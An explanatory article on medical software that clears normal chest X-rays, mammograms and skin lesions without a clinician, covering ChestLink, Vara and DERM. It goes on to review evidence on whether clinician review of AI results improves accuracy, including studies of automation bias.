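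None of this research followed patients whose X-rays ChestLink had reported without a radiologist. The most likely place for such a study is Kaunas City Polyclinic in Lithuania, which performs about 110,000 chest X-rays a year. Much like the clinic in the worked example, it uses ChestLink for preventive checkups, in this case of employees, drivers and people going to work abroad. It installed the software in 2022. Oxipit says in *Kaunas city polyclinic picks ChestLink to speed up preventative health checks* (2022) that ChestLink can report 26% of the polyclinic's X-rays automatically and that healthy patients can go home without waiting. There appear to be no published figures on what it has missed there.

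Elsewhere, ChestLink is certified for autonomous use but works under supervision. Leiden tested it on about 20,000 X-rays and reported a sensitivity of 99.9%, but a physician still validates every result. Oxipit's case study attributes this to Dutch law and the European AI Act. In Norway, the Vestre Viken health trust began a pilot in 2025 in which ChestLink writes preliminary reports for radiologists, with autonomous use as a later goal. The trust has reason to be careful about promises of saved time, because its earlier fracture-detection software improved patient flow without giving radiologists more time, according to the Norwegian Centre for E-health Research's *Five Years That Transformed Patient Flow*. British hospitals cannot use ChestLink autonomously because radiation rules require a human to sign the report.

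### Drafts for a radiologist to sign

The FDA does not appear to have authorized any software to report normal chest X-rays by itself. Sectra, the Swedish imaging company that bought Oxipit in April 2026, sells ChestLink in Europe. When it agreed to the purchase, it was still seeking approvals for other markets (Sectra, 2026). Chest X-ray software that the FDA cleared in September 2026 is assistive, since it helps to detect and locate abnormalities such as lung nodules (Hall, 2026, *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*).

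For the American market, some companies are instead developing software that drafts a report for a radiologist to correct and sign. Two such products received the FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation in 2026. The designation gives a developer more contact with the agency and priority in its review, but not permission to sell the product. Aidoc's First Read, which drafts chest X-ray reports, received it in June, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). Software from Harrison.ai received it in November. According to the company's press release, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), only 16% of devices with the designation have reached the market.

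Harrison.ai's software also analyzes earlier images, previous reports and the patient's history. This could reduce the type of mistake that Plesner attributes to missing context. The company says the drafts cut reporting time by 49% in a pilot study. It also says they contained, on average, 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed.

If the time saving holds up in ordinary work, having software draft reports would save far more time than having it sign off a tenth or a quarter of the X-rays, because drafting also speeds up the abnormal ones, which take the longest. It would also avoid the legal problem of a report with no human author. But its safety depends on the radiologist noticing errors in the draft, whereas ChestLink's safety depends on a threshold that a hospital can test in advance.

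### The radiologist's remaining work

Nash and colleagues worry that radiologists could become less accurate if software takes the easy cases. Reading only difficult X-rays is more tiring, and fatigue causes errors. Radiologists may also lose their sense of what normal looks like and start to call borderline X-rays abnormal. Trainees would be affected most, because they still need to learn to recognize a normal X-ray with confidence, a basic skill that some consider harder than spotting disease.

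These are predictions, and Nash and colleagues cite no measurements of them. At the specificities achieved so far, the proportion of normal X-rays among those left to read would often fall only modestly. In the 2023 Danish study, 28% of all the X-rays were normal, compared with 22% of those ChestLink did not clear. In the worked example, the hospital's proportion falls from 40% to 33% at the lower specificity, but to 18% at the higher one, so the concern grows as the software improves. These percentages also don't show which normal X-rays remain. The software removes the most obvious ones and leaves those that look slightly suspicious, so a trainee would still see plenty of normal X-rays, but few of the straightforward ones on which beginners learn.

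Nash and colleagues suggest more frequent breaks, teaching lists of normal X-rays, and returning a random selection of cleared cases to the radiologists' lists. Trainees could also give a second report on cases the software has called normal. The returned cases and second reports would also serve as a check on the software, but they would use up some of the time it saves. If a hospital that clears 118 of every 1,000 X-rays returned a fifth of those cleared, its radiologists would be spared 94 instead of 118.

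## Can software clear mammograms and skin lesions on its own?

Nearly everyone who attends breast screening is healthy, so it is more like the checkup clinic in the chest X-ray example than the hospital. It also takes a lot of radiologists' time. In Germany, two radiologists independently read each screening mammogram, which consists of four X-ray images, two of each breast. If either sees something suspicious, they discuss the case with a head radiologist at a consensus conference and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests.

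Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women through this process at 12 German sites. Of every 1,000 women, radiologists discussed 118 at a conference, recalled 42, recommended a biopsy for 10 and diagnosed breast cancer in 6. Finding those six cancers took at least 2,000 readings. Since about 97% of mammograms are normal, software could save much of this work even if it cleared only the most obviously normal ones.

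### Vara's certificate

On September 2, 2026, Vara (2026) announced a class IIb CE mark for what it calls autonomous triage, a form of autonomous rule-out in which at least one radiologist reads every exam the software does not clear. The certificate covers only organized screening, so a human still reads the exam of a woman who sees her doctor about a lump. Eleven months earlier, Vara (2025) had obtained a certificate for its software as an independent second reader, which replaces one of the two radiologists.

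The workload depends heavily on whether "at least one" means one radiologist or two. Suppose the software clears 57 of every 100 exams, about the share it labeled normal in the German study. Two radiologists reading the other 43 would do 86 readings instead of 200, and a single radiologist would do 43.

Vara attributes the certificate largely to a monitoring system called ATMON. ATMON first sets an operating threshold for each site, then tracks changes in the mammography machines, the system's technical health, daily signals of the software's performance, and the site's cancer detection and recall rates. If these signals move outside set limits, ATMON returns the whole site to full radiologist reading. Vara presents this as the continuous human oversight that the EU AI Act will require. In its announcements, the company does not give the limits or say how quickly ATMON would react.

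This monitoring is needed because a threshold that works on one set of images may behave differently on another. A new mammography machine could shift the software's scores, causing the same threshold to clear more exams. ATMON could detect that shift within days. It would take much longer to detect missed cancers, because they are found only through symptoms or a later mammogram. At the rate in the German study, the software at a typical site would miss two or three cancers a year that a radiologist would have found.

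### What PRAIM tested

PRAIM, the study by Eisemann and colleagues, is an important part of Vara's evidence for the certificate. Vara funded it, according to MedTech Dive, and the company's co-founder Stefan Bunk is its second author. But The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out that the study tested a different use of the software. In PRAIM, radiologists still read every exam.

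The software helped radiologists by labeling some exams "normal" in their list of cases and by providing a "safety net" for exams it classified as highly suspicious. If a radiologist judged such an exam normal, the software showed an alert, marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, and their recall rate was slightly lower with it. The study was not randomized, and radiologists chose whether to use the software for each exam. Some used it for the exams labeled normal and then switched to their usual program for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the comparison group. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this imbalance, and the result held up in several alternative analyses.

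The 262,055 exams labeled normal (56.7% of the total) provide better evidence about autonomous use. Radiologists recalled 3,067 of the women who had these exams and found cancer in 45. If nobody had read the exams, the program would have missed those 45 of its 2,881 cancers (1.6%), or about one for every 5,800 exams cleared. It would also have spared about 3,000 healthy women a recall, or 67 for each cancer missed. Reading these exams was a very inefficient way to find cancer, since radiologists recalled only about six healthy women for each cancer they found in the study as a whole.

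The figure of 45 may be too low, because it includes only cancers that the radiologists noticed. Among exams the software labeled normal, they found 13 cancers per 100,000 when at least one radiologist used the software and 23 when neither did. The numbers are small, and the two groups of women may have differed. But the gap is what one would expect if radiologists looked less carefully at exams the software had already called normal.

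Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened in the software group if nobody had read the exams labeled normal. Cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the comparison group, and recalls 15.0% lower. Most of the gain in detection came from the safety net, whose alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Leaving exams unread can only reduce the number of cancers found. A screening program that adopted the autonomous function without the safety net should not expect the same gain.

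### Comparing software alone with two radiologists

Before PRAIM, researchers had simulated leaving some mammograms unread by radiologists. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*, a review, describes one such study on stored exams. The software cleared the exams it judged normal, recalled women with suspicious ones and left only the middle group to radiologists, which cut their workload by 62.6% without a meaningful loss of sensitivity. Such a study cannot show what would have happened to women whom only the software found suspicious, because nobody investigated them at the time.

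The Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study solved this problem. In *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023), two radiologists and Lunit's INSIGHT MMG software each read the mammograms of 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital without knowing what the others had decided. If any of them flagged an exam, two radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman. The researchers could then work out which cancers each combination of readers would have found.

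The software alone would have detected 246 cancers, compared with 250 for the two radiologists, and cut recalls by 47%, from 1,629 to 861. It flagged 19 cancers that both radiologists had passed as normal, but missed 23 that at least one of them had flagged. One radiologist and the software together would have found 261 cancers.

"Software alone" describes only the first reading here. Radiologists would still have discussed the 3,162 exams the software flagged, and their judgment kept recalls low. The other 94% of exams would have had no human reader. That is a much more radical change than Vara's certificate allows, since Vara's software closes only clearly normal cases.

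Dembrower and colleagues ran the study at one hospital with one make of mammography machine and partial funding from Lunit. They excluded women with breast implants, a previous breast cancer or a very high inherited risk. Their test for "no worse than two radiologists" allowed a generous loss of up to 15% of cancers, although the confidence interval suggests that the true loss was at most 7%. The study also shows why a site's operating point needs checking. The researchers set the threshold on older mammograms so that the software and one radiologist would find 2% more cancers than two radiologists, but the actual increase was 4%.

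A trial in Córdoba, Spain, is closer to Vara's autonomous triage. It used ScreenPoint Medical's Transpara software, which gives each exam a risk score. Under the plan in CenterWatch's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs in Córdoba (AITIC)*, radiologists would read only exams scoring above 7. The trial included 31,301 women, and each exam went through two strategies, according to ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms*. In the usual strategy, two radiologists read every exam. In the other, low-risk exams counted as normal without a reading, and two radiologists read the rest with the software's help.

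Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the second strategy cut the radiologists' workload by 63.6%. It raised the number of cancers found from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women, but also the recall rate from 4.8% to 5.5%. Across the trial, that is about 31 more cancers and 220 more recalls. As in PRAIM, the extra cancers must have come from the exams that radiologists read with the software's help. Both increases occurred with ordinary mammograms. With tomosynthesis, which images the breast in thin slices, detection and recall stayed about the same while the workload fell by 65.5%.

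| | PRAIM, recalculated | ScreenTrustCAD, software alone | Córdoba trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 461,818 | 55,581 | 31,301 |
| Exams with no human reader | 57% | 94% | about 64% |
| Cancers found per 1,000, with software | 6.7 | 4.4 | 7.3 |
| Cancers found per 1,000, two radiologists | 5.7 | 4.5 | 6.3 |
| Recalls per 1,000, with software | 33 | 15 | 55 |
| Recalls per 1,000, two radiologists | 38 | 29 | 48 |

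Radiologists read every exam in these three studies, so the software never cleared a woman on its own. Researchers could therefore count the cancers that the software would have missed. But the studies don't show how well radiologists would work if they no longer saw the easy cases.

### Cancers between screening rounds

Finding more cancers at screening is not always a benefit. In PRAIM, more than half of the increase was in ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts. Some of these cancers would never have become invasive, so finding them can lead to unnecessary treatment. A better measure is whether there are fewer interval cancers, which are found after a normal screening result and before the next round, often because the woman notices a lump.

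The best evidence on interval cancers comes from MASAI, a randomized Swedish trial in which software decided whether one or two radiologists should read each exam. Gommers and colleagues published the results in January 2026. According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, sensitivity was 80.5% with the software and 73.8% with ordinary double reading, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The software group had fewer invasive interval cancers and fewer large ones. The trial strongly supports using software to decide how many radiologists read an exam, but it is much weaker evidence for having none, because a radiologist read even the lowest-risk exams.

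There are no comparable results for unread exams. Eisemann and colleagues were still waiting for two to three years of follow-up data when they published PRAIM's results. ScreenTrustCAD cannot compare interval cancers between strategies because every woman had all three readings. The Córdoba trial focused on workload, detection and recall.

No national screening program appears to permit autonomous triage yet. Vara says that use depends on national guidelines, some of which do not allow it, and hopes that the certificate will lead to more research. More than half of Germany's national program runs on Vara's software, but the program's binding guideline requires two radiologists to read each mammogram.

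### DERM and the urgent skin cancer referral

Most people referred for suspected skin cancer do not have it. British dermatology services receive about 1.2 million referrals a year. About 60% are urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer, and only 6% of these turn out to be cancer. These figures come from *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service (NHS) on which treatments and tests to use.

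DERM, made by the London company Skin Analytics, has a CE mark in class III, the highest risk class. It can discharge a patient from the urgent pathway without a dermatologist. A trained member of staff photographs the lesion with a smartphone and a dermoscopic lens, which magnifies the skin and shows structures below its surface. DERM then assigns the lesion to one of seven categories:

- three types of skin cancer: melanoma, squamous cell carcinoma and basal cell carcinoma
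- intra-epidermal carcinoma, an early form confined to the top layer of skin
- actinic keratosis, a patch of sun damage that can become cancerous
- atypical nevus, an unusual-looking mole
- benign

If a lesion has features of more than one category, DERM assigns it to the most serious one. After a benign result, the patient receives advice on when to seek help again. A dermatologist reviews all other cases remotely.

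DERM cannot assess about a quarter of lesions on the urgent pathway, such as those under hair or nails, on the palms or soles, or on the lips and other moist surfaces. Patients with these lesions need a human assessment.

### How many cancers does DERM miss?

Walton, Llewellyn and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence for NICE in *Artificial Intelligence technologies for assessing skin lesions*. They put DERM's sensitivity for any skin cancer at 96.1% and its specificity at 65.4%. They estimated that about half of all patients might go home without a dermatologist's assessment, but that a small number of cancers would be missed.

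NICE compared DERM with dermatologists in two studies. In one, DERM found 94.0% of cancers and remote dermatologists found 97.0%, with similar specificity. In the other, DERM found 96.0% and dermatologists who saw the patients in person found 93.8%. DERM's specificity in that study was much lower, at 45.0% compared with 77.4%. The differences in sensitivity could be due to chance. Neither study was designed to show that DERM is as sensitive as dermatologists, and NICE concluded only that there was no evidence that DERM is less sensitive.

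In an NHS report covering more than 33,500 patients, DERM had a negative predictive value of 99.8%, compared with 98.9% for dermatologists in person (Philpott, 2024, *NHS report touts effectiveness of Skin Analytics’ DERM AI melanoma tool*). Only 6% of urgent referrals have cancer, so discharging everybody would already give a negative predictive value of 94%. The small difference between DERM and the dermatologists could be because the dermatologists' patients were more likely to have cancer.

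Melanoma is the main concern, because it can spread and kill. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) reported a sensitivity for melanoma of 95% to 100% at two NHS hospitals. The largest set of results is in a conference poster by company employees, *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence* (McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues), which covered 116,419 lesions that DERM assessed between December 2023 and November 2025. DERM detected 96.9% of all melanomas, missing about 59 of 1,889. It detected 98.1% of invasive melanomas, so it was more likely to miss melanomas that had not yet grown below the top layer of skin.

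A dermatologist gave a second opinion on every lesion in that study, so the dermatologist could still catch a cancer that DERM missed. These opinions also served as the reference standard for benign lesions that nobody biopsied, so the study could not count a melanoma that DERM and the dermatologist both classified as benign. Another 22.5% of the lesions had no confirmed outcome.

### What the second reader adds

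Most of the NHS data come from services in which a dermatologist checked DERM's proposed discharges, a step the NHS calls a second read. NIHR ARC KSS's *Evaluation of Deep Ensemble for the Recognition of Malignancy (DERM)*, which the British government commissioned, examined this step at four sites. The second readers overturned 754 of the proposed discharges (36%). Only seven of these patients had cancer, mostly low-risk basal cell carcinoma, and hospital dermatologists later discharged 41% of the 754. The second read caught about one cancer for every 300 discharges that DERM proposed, and it kept about 107 people without cancer on the urgent pathway for each cancer it caught.

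A hospital service in Salford, near Manchester, found proportionally more missed cancers. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) covers the first 1,230 lesions that DERM assessed there. Dermatologists remotely reviewed 311 lesions for which DERM had suggested a diagnosis and sent 80 of the patients to a clinic. Four of those patients had cancers that DERM had called benign: one squamous cell carcinoma and three basal cell carcinomas. That is at least one in 78 of the reviewed lesions, but four cases are too few to show that DERM did worse in Salford than elsewhere.

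Three more patients had cancers that DERM had labeled actinic keratosis, including one invasive melanoma. All three saw a dermatologist, because DERM does not discharge patients with that label. But a hospital that gave actinic keratosis a low priority could leave such a patient waiting for months. A service's safety therefore depends on how it handles each label as well as on DERM's accuracy. Earnshaw and colleagues concluded that it may be too early to remove the human check.

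The case for removing the second read is that dermatologists are scarce and it uses up much of the time that DERM saves. Skin Analytics estimates in *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* that a hospital with 10,000 urgent referrals a year would save about 900 dermatologist appointments and £60,000 by dropping it. According to NICE, the second read might raise sensitivity from 95% to about 98%. If DERM could assess all 10,000 patients and 6% of them had cancer, that increase would mean finding 18 more cancers. A hospital might reasonably keep or drop the second read, depending on how many patients are waiting and how many of the 18 cancers would be melanomas.

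### NICE's conditional approval

NICE's draft guidance had called for more research before the NHS used DERM. The final May 2025 guidance allows its use for three years while Skin Analytics collects more evidence. Services can use it with or without human review, but NICE recommends review for people with black or brown skin. One of the two comparison studies included no patients with black skin, and in the other they made up 1%. DERM had missed no cancers among people with brown or black skin in the company's recent data, but NICE considered the numbers too small to rely on. NICE reviewed the guidance in March 2026 and left the recommendations unchanged.

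NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* advises hospitals to consider starting with a second read and says they can move to autonomous use once they are confident in how the service works locally. It also tells them to get patients' informed consent. Skin Analytics says 25 NHS organizations use DERM but does not say how many discharge patients without a second read. In Salford, a dermatologist checked every proposed discharge.

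### After a missed cancer

By the company's figures, about one in 200 lesions that DERM clears is a skin cancer, and about one in 1,000 is a melanoma. In PRAIM, one in 5,800 exams labeled normal came from a woman in whom radiologists found breast cancer. The two measures differ slightly, and most of the skin cancers are less dangerous than breast cancer. The rate is higher for DERM mainly because cancer is much more common among people with a suspicious lesion than among women who attend routine screening.

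If the software misses a woman's breast cancer, she can have another mammogram about two years later. By then the tumor will probably be larger, and Vara's software can compare the new images with those from up to three earlier rounds. This does not help women who skip the next round or have reached the upper age limit, and it comes too late for a fast-growing cancer. For most of the others, the next mammogram is a second chance to find the cancer without the woman having to notice anything.

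Patients whom DERM discharges have no follow-up appointment. NHS England advises them to keep watching the lesion and seek help if it continues to change or causes concern. A skin lesion is visible, unlike a small breast tumor, and a basal cell carcinoma usually grows slowly enough that a delay does limited harm. With melanoma, a delay can be fatal, and a patient who has been told that a mole is benign has less reason to worry about a gradual change. The four-site evaluation found no sign of patients returning within six months with a cancer that the second reader had wrongly discharged. However, six months is a short time for a slow-growing cancer, and a dermatologist had checked all of those patients' photographs. There appears to be no similar follow-up of patients whom DERM discharged on its own.

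## Would a clinician in the loop catch the machine's errors?

Hospitals that do not trust software to work alone usually have a clinician check its results, as in Salford, where dermatologists check DERM's. To correct the software's mistakes without overturning its correct answers, the clinician must be able to tell the two apart, which takes skill, enough time to look properly, and an opinion that the software's answer has not already swayed. People who favor this arrangement tend to assume that the clinician will manage this, in which case the pair would always be at least as accurate as the software.

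A reviewer can fail by accepting a wrong answer because the computer gave it. Researchers found this automation bias among readers of ECGs. It leaves the patient no worse off than the software alone would. A reviewer can also fail by overturning a correct answer, which makes the result worse than if nobody had checked.

### When does review raise accuracy?

Suppose software is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and a reader corrects half of its 100 errors. If the reader also overturns 27 of the correct answers (3%), accuracy rises from 90% to 92.3%. If the reader overturns 72 of them (8%), accuracy falls to 87.8%. In general, review raises accuracy only if

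share of errors corrected × (1 − software's accuracy) > share of correct answers overturned × software's accuracy.

The table shows how selective a reader who corrects half of the errors has to be.

| Software's accuracy | Errors per 1,000 cases | Errors corrected | Correct answers the reader can overturn before accuracy falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 100 | 100 of 800 (12.5%) |
| 90% | 100 | 50 | 50 of 900 (5.6%) |
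| 95% | 50 | 25 | 25 of 950 (2.6%) |
| 99% | 10 | 5 | 5 of 990 (0.5%) |

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves a more general version of this rule and applies it to seven sets of readings by clinicians. In each, the clinicians gave their own diagnosis, then saw an AI's answer and made a final decision. The AI was a real product in the spine and colorectal studies and a simulation in the others. The last two columns are calculated from the published counts.

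| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with AI | AI errors corrected | Correct AI answers overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 203 of 306 | 249 of 1,242 |
| ECG | 59% | 70% | 66% | 72 of 252 | 102 of 588 |
| Bleeding risk, colonoscopy | 73% | 83% | 78% | 414 of 852 | 702 of 4,297 |
| Inflammation, capsule endoscopy | 78% | 81% | 80% | 339 of 860 | 360 of 3,620 |
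| Severity of colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 546 of 869 | 360 of 3,467 |
| Spinal fractures, X-ray | 79% | 78% | 88% | 55 of 64 | 25 of 224 |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 1,199 of 2,865 | 424 of 7,715 |

The knee radiologists corrected two-thirds of the AI's errors, but they also overturned 20% of its correct answers, so the final decisions were less accurate than the AI alone. The colorectal specialists corrected only 42% of the errors but overturned just 5.5% of the correct answers, and accuracy rose by seven points. The share of errors a reader catches is therefore not enough to judge whether review helps. The AI was better than the clinicians to begin with in all four tasks where review lowered accuracy, while the clinicians were at least slightly better in the other three.

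Accuracy counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as equal errors, which is wrong for cancer screening. The second readers of DERM's proposed discharges lowered accuracy because they kept many people without cancer on the urgent pathway for each cancer they caught, but a hospital might reasonably accept that. They also saw only the proposed discharges, so they could not miss a cancer by overruling a correct flag, as a clinician who also reviews the flagged cases can.

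### Following wrong advice

The best-known experiment on automation bias in medical imaging is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
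|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The figures probably overstate the danger to patients, since a rating can be off by one category without changing the woman's care. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than a hospital would knowingly accept. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, cautions against applying the results directly to practice because the AI was simulated.

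A more reliable system may make clinicians less careful. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a high-quality AI evaluated résumés less carefully, and performed worse, than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. Radiologists are probably tempted to stop looking in a similar way when a mammogram program is almost always right.

Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulging arteries) on brain scans. When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 with or without the AI. In the pathology experiment *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), wrong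 advice led readers to abandon a correct first assessment at a rate of 7%. Time pressure did not make this more frequent but seemed to make the consequences worse.

Physicians who use chatbots have the same problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions. These doctors scored 14 percentage points lower than the others across all six cases, after adjustment. If the errors didn't affect their scores on the other three cases, they scored about 28 points lower on the three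 cases with planted errors.

### Discounting good advice

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite problem in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They had 227 professional radiologists estimate the probability of disease on chest X-rays from 324 patients, with and without an AI's estimates, and with and without the patient's clinical history. Five experienced chest radiologists set the reference standard.

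The AI, a 2019 design, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its estimates, they moved toward them but did not become more accurate on average. Their accuracy rose when the AI's estimate indicated with confidence that disease was absent and fell when the estimate was uncertain.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight compared with their own. They also treated it as independent evidence, although both estimates were based on the same X-ray. If a harmless shadow looks like disease to a radiologist and the software also flags it, the flag adds little evidence, but the radiologist may count it as independent confirmation. Combining the two estimates correctly would have been more accurate than using the AI alone, so the radiologists' estimates did contain useful information that the AI's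 lacked.

The results may differ from those of the mammogram experiment because the advice took a different form. Dratsch and colleagues gave radiologists a definite category, while Agarwal and colleagues gave them probabilities and 50 practice examples. Nobody has tested that explanation by varying only the form of the advice.

The lack of improvement also depends partly on the measure. Martin (2026) reanalyzed the same experiment in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, using yes-or-no answers for 15 findings instead of probabilities for two. Accuracy rose only slightly with the AI, from 90.09% to 90.61%. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy gained more from the AI.

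### What happens in routine practice?

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) analyzed 117,063 CT scans read by 389 radiologists at an American health system that introduced software to detect blood clots in the lungs. Radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the software reported in the first year, but only 12% by the second. They may have learned that the software was usually right, or they may have started checking less carefully. No independent panel reread the scans, so the study does not show which explanation is right.

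The rate at which radiologists reported a clot on a scan the software had cleared, which is the important figure for autonomous rule-out, stayed at 2–3% throughout. The makers sell this software only as an aid, and if most of those clots were real, nobody should let it clear scans alone. But the radiologists may have been wrong in some cases. A few of these patients had another scan within 30 days, and on 54% of the repeat scans neither the software nor the radiologist reported a clot. Either the first diagnosis was a false alarm or the clot had gone by the second scan.

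### Clinician plus AI, or AI alone?

Most studies of assistive AI compare clinicians who have it with clinicians who don't. A hospital deciding whether to remove the clinician needs to compare clinicians using the AI with the AI alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments, from medicine and other fields, that reported results for people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed differences in performance as numbers of standard deviations to compare tests with different scales.

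Humans and AI working together beat the human alone by 0.64 standard deviations but did 0.23 worse than the better of the two. When the human was better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone. Two experiments with the same design show this difference. In sorting photographs of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

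The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and AI has improved greatly since then. If the pattern holds, review will lower accuracy in a growing number of tasks. More recent medical trials fit the pattern fairly well, though most tested chatbots on written cases rather than image-reading software. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the unaided physicians.

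In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tried to do better by changing how doctors and the AI worked together. Their version of GPT-4 gave its own assessment, compared it with the doctor's and pointed out where the two disagreed. In a randomized trial with 70 physicians, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who gave their own first scored 82%. Doctors without AI scored 75%. Seeing the AI's opinion second raised the score for the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12.

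This was a clear improvement for the doctors, but the AI alone scored 87%, or 90% according to the paper's abstract. The difference between the AI-alone score and the combined scores was not statistically significant, and the AI-alone score rests on only 30 responses. When the AI received the doctor's answers along with the case, its assessment, which was meant to be independent, also appeared to shift toward those answers.

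There is less evidence from imaging. *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography*, a 2026 meta-analysis, reports sensitivity of 89% for AI alone, 88% for clinicians with AI and 83% for clinicians alone, with specificity of 92–93% for all three. Only three studies tested clinicians with AI, so this is weak evidence that clinicians add nothing to the AI's accuracy.

Some combinations of clinician and AI do outperform the AI alone, including three in the table from Campagner and colleagues. In the Stockholm mammography study, one radiologist and the software, reading separately, together found more cancers than the software alone. *Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound* used a formula to average senior doctors' confidence with the AI's probability. The combined score was 98.1% accurate, compared with 96.8%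 for the doctors and 97% for the AI. The test had only 100 cases, and the figures come from partly different sets of images, so the gain may not be real.

### Dividing the cases

If clinicians and software do not combine well on the same image, one answer is to stop asking them to. Pranav Rajpurkar, a co-author of the study by Agarwal and colleagues, and the physician Eric Topol argued for this in a 2025 editorial. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes the three arrangements they propose:

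- The software prepares the case, for example by summarizing the patient's records, and the radiologist interprets the image.
- The radiologist interprets the image first, and the software then drafts the report and suggests follow-up.
- Software handles some cases alone and radiologists handle others alone, with the remainder going to both.

In the first two arrangements, the software does not offer a diagnosis before the radiologist has made one, so the radiologist has nothing to follow blindly or wrongly reject. The third, called case allocation, includes autonomous rule-out. Rajpurkar considers it the most promising, according to Radiology Today, but he also has a company that develops AI for radiology.

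Agarwal and colleagues calculated how cases might be divided between AI and radiologists for airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung that can indicate pneumonia. They assumed that a radiologist's reading costs $10. If a missed case cost less than $100, the best policy would be to let the AI decide almost every case. If a missed case cost far more, radiologists would take part in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's estimate, and the AI alone would decide the cases in which it was confident.

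The calculation considers one disease at a time, which makes dividing cases between software and radiologists look easier than it is. If software is confident about a patient's lungs but not the heart, a radiologist still has to look at the X-ray. Radiologists might also read differently if they knew they received only cases that were difficult for the software. And under case allocation, no radiologist sees the X-ray when the software is confident and wrong. Rajpurkar and Topol themselves reject complete automation and call for pilot programs that measure accuracy and patient outcomes.

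### What else does a reader contribute?

A clinician often knows things about the patient that the software does not. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, clinical history brought radiologists' estimates 4% closer to the reference standard, but the AI's estimates did not significantly improve them. This advantage may shrink because Harrison.ai and others now give their software the patient's history. A clinician can also notice disease that the software was not built to report. Most of these experiments did not measure this.

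Another argument for clinician review is that somebody should answer for the result. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) describes human review as a commitment to keep authority and accountability with the clinical expert. A patient may reasonably want that even if it makes the diagnosis no more accurate. But a clinician who signs hundreds of results with no realistic chance of spotting the errors takes the blame for them and doesn't prevent them.

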